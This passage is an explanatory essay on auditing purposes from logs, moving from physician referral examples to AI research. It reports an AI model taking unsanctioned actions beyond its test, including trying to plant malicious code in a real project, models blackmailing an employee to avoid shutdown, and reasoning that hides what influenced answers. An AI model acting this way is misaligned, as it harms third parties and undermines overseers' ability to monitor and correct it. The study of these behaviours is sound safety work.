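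Sometimes the log doesn't record the conduct that the rule restricts. Tschantz, Datta and Wing's *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* describes an advertising network that promises not to use visitors' gender to choose advertisements. The network's database returns a visitor's gender along with other information, so looking a visitor up doesn't break the promise. One advertisement is worth 9 if a woman sees it and 3 if a man does, a second is worth 3 for a woman and 9 for a man, and a third is worth 7 for everyone. Half the visitors are women. A network that ignored gender would expect only 6 from either of the first two, so it would show everyone the third. If the log shows that women and men saw different advertisements, the network broke its promise.

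If everyone saw the third advertisement, the network may have kept its promise, or it may have considered gender and chosen that advertisement for another reason. Tschantz and colleagues therefore give two definitions of obeying the rule. The *cognitive* definition requires the network to have actually planned without using gender, while the *behaviourist* definition requires only that its conduct be consistent with such planning. An auditor who has only a log can check only the behaviourist definition.

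### "Only for" and "not for"

An observer uses the same comparison in opposite ways to check a rule that allows an action *only for* treatment and one that forbids it *for* profit.

| Rule | If the log doesn't fit the purpose named in the rule | If the log fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | The physician broke the rule | Inconclusive |
| Not for profit | The physician obeyed the rule | Inconclusive |

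An auditor can prove that someone broke an "only for" rule, but not that they obeyed it. With a "not for" rule, the auditor can prove only that someone obeyed it. A physician can obey a rule against acting for profit and still make money, as long as they ignore the money when deciding what to do.

For the second row of the table, the auditor should check each log only as far as the referral. Both logs then fit profit. If the auditor checks the complete logs, both referrals would be classed as "not for profit", because making a diagnosis earns no fee and someone planning only for profit would have stopped after sending the record. But a physician who refers patients for money may still diagnose them, if only to keep the job. The diagnosis therefore shows that the physician wasn't planning for profit *alone*, but some of the steps may still have been for profit.

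Because many actions fit more than one purpose, Tschantz and colleagues suggest that an auditor enforcing a "not for" rule should investigate only logs that fit the forbidden purpose and don't fit an allowed one. The auditor would then investigate the referral after the clear X-ray but not the one after the unclear X-ray.

### Honest people who plan badly

The referral after the clear X-ray is a violation only if the physician plans as well as the model assumes. A physician who overlooked what the X-ray showed, or who thought a second opinion was worth the delay, would have left the same log. We concluded earlier that a referral made after overlooking the X-ray result is for a diagnosis. Tschantz and colleagues accept that their model sets "unrealistically high standards" for people.

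Another of their examples shows how high these standards are. A regional organisation stores patients' records, which physicians may read only for treatment. A physician with some free time can either read a stored record, which helps only if that patient comes in next, or study, which helps with any patient. In one version, there is a 97% chance that some patient comes in next and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is a particular patient whose record is stored. Reading that patient's record is then the better choice only if it would improve their treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would (0.97 ÷ 0.0001).

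Tschantz and colleagues don't expect physicians to do this calculation between appointments. They suggest that the organisation run the audit on simulated logs in advance and turn the results into a simple instruction, such as not to read a record unless the patient is much more likely than average to come in. It would be fairer to judge physicians by an instruction like this than by the calculation behind it.

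### Weighing goals by probability

Another way to allow for mistakes is to ask how probable each goal is. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum took this approach in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). *Inverse planning* reverses ordinary planning by working from an agent's actions back to its likely goal. As Tschantz and colleagues describe the method, a goal becomes more probable the better the agent's actions serve it. A goal can keep some probability even if a perfect planner with that goal would never have acted that way.

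The calculation uses Bayes' theorem:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

For example, suppose one in ten physicians who own a private practice refers patients for the fee, and the rest care only about treatment. If an X-ray is clear, a physician who wants the fee refers the patient 90% of the time, and an honest physician does so 5% of the time by mistake. If the X-ray is unclear, both always refer the patient.

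| What the auditor sees | Probability that the physician wants the fee |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| A referral after an unclear X-ray | 10% |
| One referral after a clear X-ray | 67% |
| Two referrals after clear X-rays | 97% |
| One clear X-ray and no referral | About 1% |

An honest physician who makes one mistake will come under suspicion, but the auditor won't treat the mistake as proof. The last row also shows that a log can support the physician's stated reason, which wasn't possible when the auditor asked only whether the log was consistent with that reason.

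These results depend on our assumptions. The 97% figure assumes that an honest physician's mistakes are independent. But a physician who sends off every record from habit will make the same mistake each time, so we would learn little from a second referral. We also considered only two goals. If the physician was collecting unusual X-rays for a research paper, we would wrongly attribute the referrals to the fee. Tschantz and colleagues also point out that most methods for recognising plans assume that the agent isn't trying to mislead the observer, but a physician facing an audit may well be.

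In their later paper, Tschantz and colleagues say that they ask whether conduct *could* be for a purpose, while others try to estimate the probability that it is. A hospital could reasonably use such probabilities to decide which physicians to investigate, and ask for stronger evidence before punishing anyone.

### Giving the agent the goal in advance

In the table, a referral after an unclear X-ray leaves the probability at 10%. Even a hundred such referrals would leave it there, because both kinds of physician always make them. To tell the two kinds apart, we have to change their situation. For example, the hospital could give the physician a reliable diagnosis from a colleague just before the referral goes out. A physician who accepts that diagnosis but still sends the record isn't sending it to get a diagnosis.

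This applies the idea behind Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, which is to guarantee an outcome and ask whether the agent still has a reason to act. Their behavioural version requires only that we can change the situation and watch what the agent does. Roughly, if an agent acts differently once we guarantee an outcome, it intended that outcome. They prove that the behavioural version agrees with the definition for an agent that always responds to such changes in the best way for itself, given an extra assumption about ties.

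Ward and colleagues illustrate the test with programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. A program trained on that version runs to the end and gets the coin, which fits both the goal of getting the coin and that of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so it wasn't running there to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many different places no longer ran to the end when the coin was right in front of it, so that program did intend to get the coin.

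This test can miss a goal when an agent has more than one. If a program had two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end, and either was enough to make it run, it would keep running after we gave it the coin. The full definition deals with this by guaranteeing sets of outcomes, but Ward and colleagues say checking every set isn't feasible in practice.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to get emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had therefore intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and it stopped if the user mentioned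 a banana first, but not if the user mentioned an apple.

In one of their tests, a user asked GPT-4 to translate some dangerous instructions, and it did. Strangely, GPT-4 refused when the user added that they already knew how to do what the instructions described. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text *in order to* teach the user to do it.

Ward and colleagues suggest two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user mentioned it, just as Louis didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle. In that case the definition gives the wrong answer. Or GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the user's remark may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. They say that teaching the user may then have been intentional. But the test wouldn't show that, because GPT-4 would have refused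 in response to the remark, not because the user no longer needed teaching.

The user's remark both guaranteed the outcome and drew attention to the subject of the text. We could separate these effects by trying a remark that mentions the subject without claiming any knowledge of it. If GPT-4 refuses in that case too, its refusal is no evidence of whether it meant to teach the user.

### Replaying an AI agent's decisions

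Researchers can restart an AI agent from the same point as often as they like, whereas a hospital can't make a physician repeat the same afternoon. Researchers did this after an incident in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. One of the models was Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network and also had access to the real internet. In the most serious case, AISI (2026) reports, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project run by people unconnected to the test, but nobody was harmed.

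Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Since most runs contained no such action, researchers can learn very little from a single replay. Suppose they remove something they suspect was the model's reason and see no unsanctioned actions in ten replays. If each run has a 9 in 43 chance of containing one, this would happen about one time in ten even if the change had no effect. Researchers therefore have to compare rates over many replays.

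In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulated copies of the original test. As in July, the model often concluded, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were only part of a simulation. Its reasoning was no better in the replays, where this conclusion happened to be true, than in July, when it was false.

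"These people aren't real" is a reason for thinking that a step is harmless, not a goal. We can still test whether it influenced the model by giving the model a reason to reject it, such as telling it that its target is a real person, and seeing whether it attacks less often. If the rate of attacks doesn't fall, the belief may have made no difference, or the model may not have believed the researchers, since a simulation could also include a statement that somebody is real.

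Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This makes the attacks harder to explain as honest mistakes, but doesn't rule that out, because a model may judge a situation differently when answering a question about it than when working on a task. They found similar results with models from other companies.

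They warn that invalid justifications could make it harder to monitor AI agents by reading their reasoning. They also recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is a simulation.

None of this shows whether the model attacked in order to retrieve the protected data. Researchers could test that with Ward and colleagues' method, by giving the model the data at the start and seeing whether it still attacked.

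### Removing a sentence from the reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer or act, which gives an observer a record that the hospital's auditor doesn't have. We can treat each sentence of the reasoning as a step and ask how much it contributed to the result.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 solutions, averaging about 144 sentences each, that a model wrote to ten difficult mathematics problems. They first tried a method from earlier work: stop the model after each sentence, make it answer immediately, and measure how much the answers change. On this measure, sentences that carried out calculations mattered most. But a plan the model had already adopted may have made a calculation inevitable, and the method then attributes the plan's effect to the calculation.

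So they also restarted the model from each sentence and let it finish the solution, 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times with the model free to write something else there. They compared the two sets of final answers. This comparison is uninformative if the model usually just rewords the original sentence, so they counted only the runs in which the new sentence had a different meaning, according to a program that scores how similar two sentences are. On this measure, the most important sentences were those in which the model made a plan or went back to reconsider something.

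One problem is to find how many binary digits you need to write the base-16 number 66666. The model's first idea was to count four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 needs only three. A sentence that makes the model recheck the first digit can therefore change the answer, whereas the model would probably have done the multiplication anyway, given its first idea.

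The filter for similar sentences checks only the sentence that takes the deleted one's place, so the same idea can still come back later. Suppose a model is considering blackmailing a man and writes, "I could use the affair as leverage." We delete this sentence and let the model continue. Three sentences later it writes, "He won't want his wife to find out," and goes on to blackmail him. The deleted sentence seems to have made no difference, but only because a later sentence repeated its idea.

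Holding the other steps fixed, as in the leave-one-out test, doesn't work well for written reasoning. If we delete a sentence but keep the later ones word for word, they may still contain whatever the model took from the deleted one.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) delete an idea again each time it reappears. They define an idea's *resilience* as the number of deletions needed to keep it out. They then measure how much the outcome changes in the runs where the idea never comes back.

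They applied this to a well-known test in which an AI agent facing shutdown can blackmail an employee over an affair. They took 20 examples of blackmail from each of four models and restarted the model 100 times from each sentence. When they used the simpler measure, which ignores ideas that come back later, every kind of sentence seemed about equally important. When they kept the ideas out, sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more than the others. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove and made almost no difference. (The size of their effect was 0.001 to 0.003 on a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For a 50–50 choice between two outcomes, that would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points.)

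The result for planning sentences is partly unsurprising, because a model that never mentions threatening somebody is unlikely to end by threatening them. The result for self-preservation is more informative, because the models gave survival as a reason and then mostly did the same thing without it. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are closer to rationalisations than to causes.

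Adding sentences to a model's reasoning can be as misleading as deleting them. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand or taken from another model's reasoning had little effect on how often the models went on to blackmail. The effect was much larger when the researchers restarted the model until it produced a sentence with the same meaning itself, and in some cases blackmail stopped altogether. Sentences the models wouldn't have written themselves often had little effect, so an experimenter who inserts a handwritten reason and sees no change shouldn't conclude that the reason has no influence.

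A model's reasoning can also leave out something that influenced its answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the model more likely to give that answer, and for each they found a response that gave it without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the opening part of the reasoning from that earlier response, and let it finish. The more of this reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning, such as whether to stop and reconsider, and no single sentence accounted for its effect.

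An unstated goal could influence a model's reasoning in the same way. Deleting every sentence about survival shows that those sentences had little effect, but the model might still be trying to survive without mentioning it. To test for the goal itself, we could tell the model at the start that nobody is going to shut it down, check that it accepts this, and see whether it still blackmails someone.
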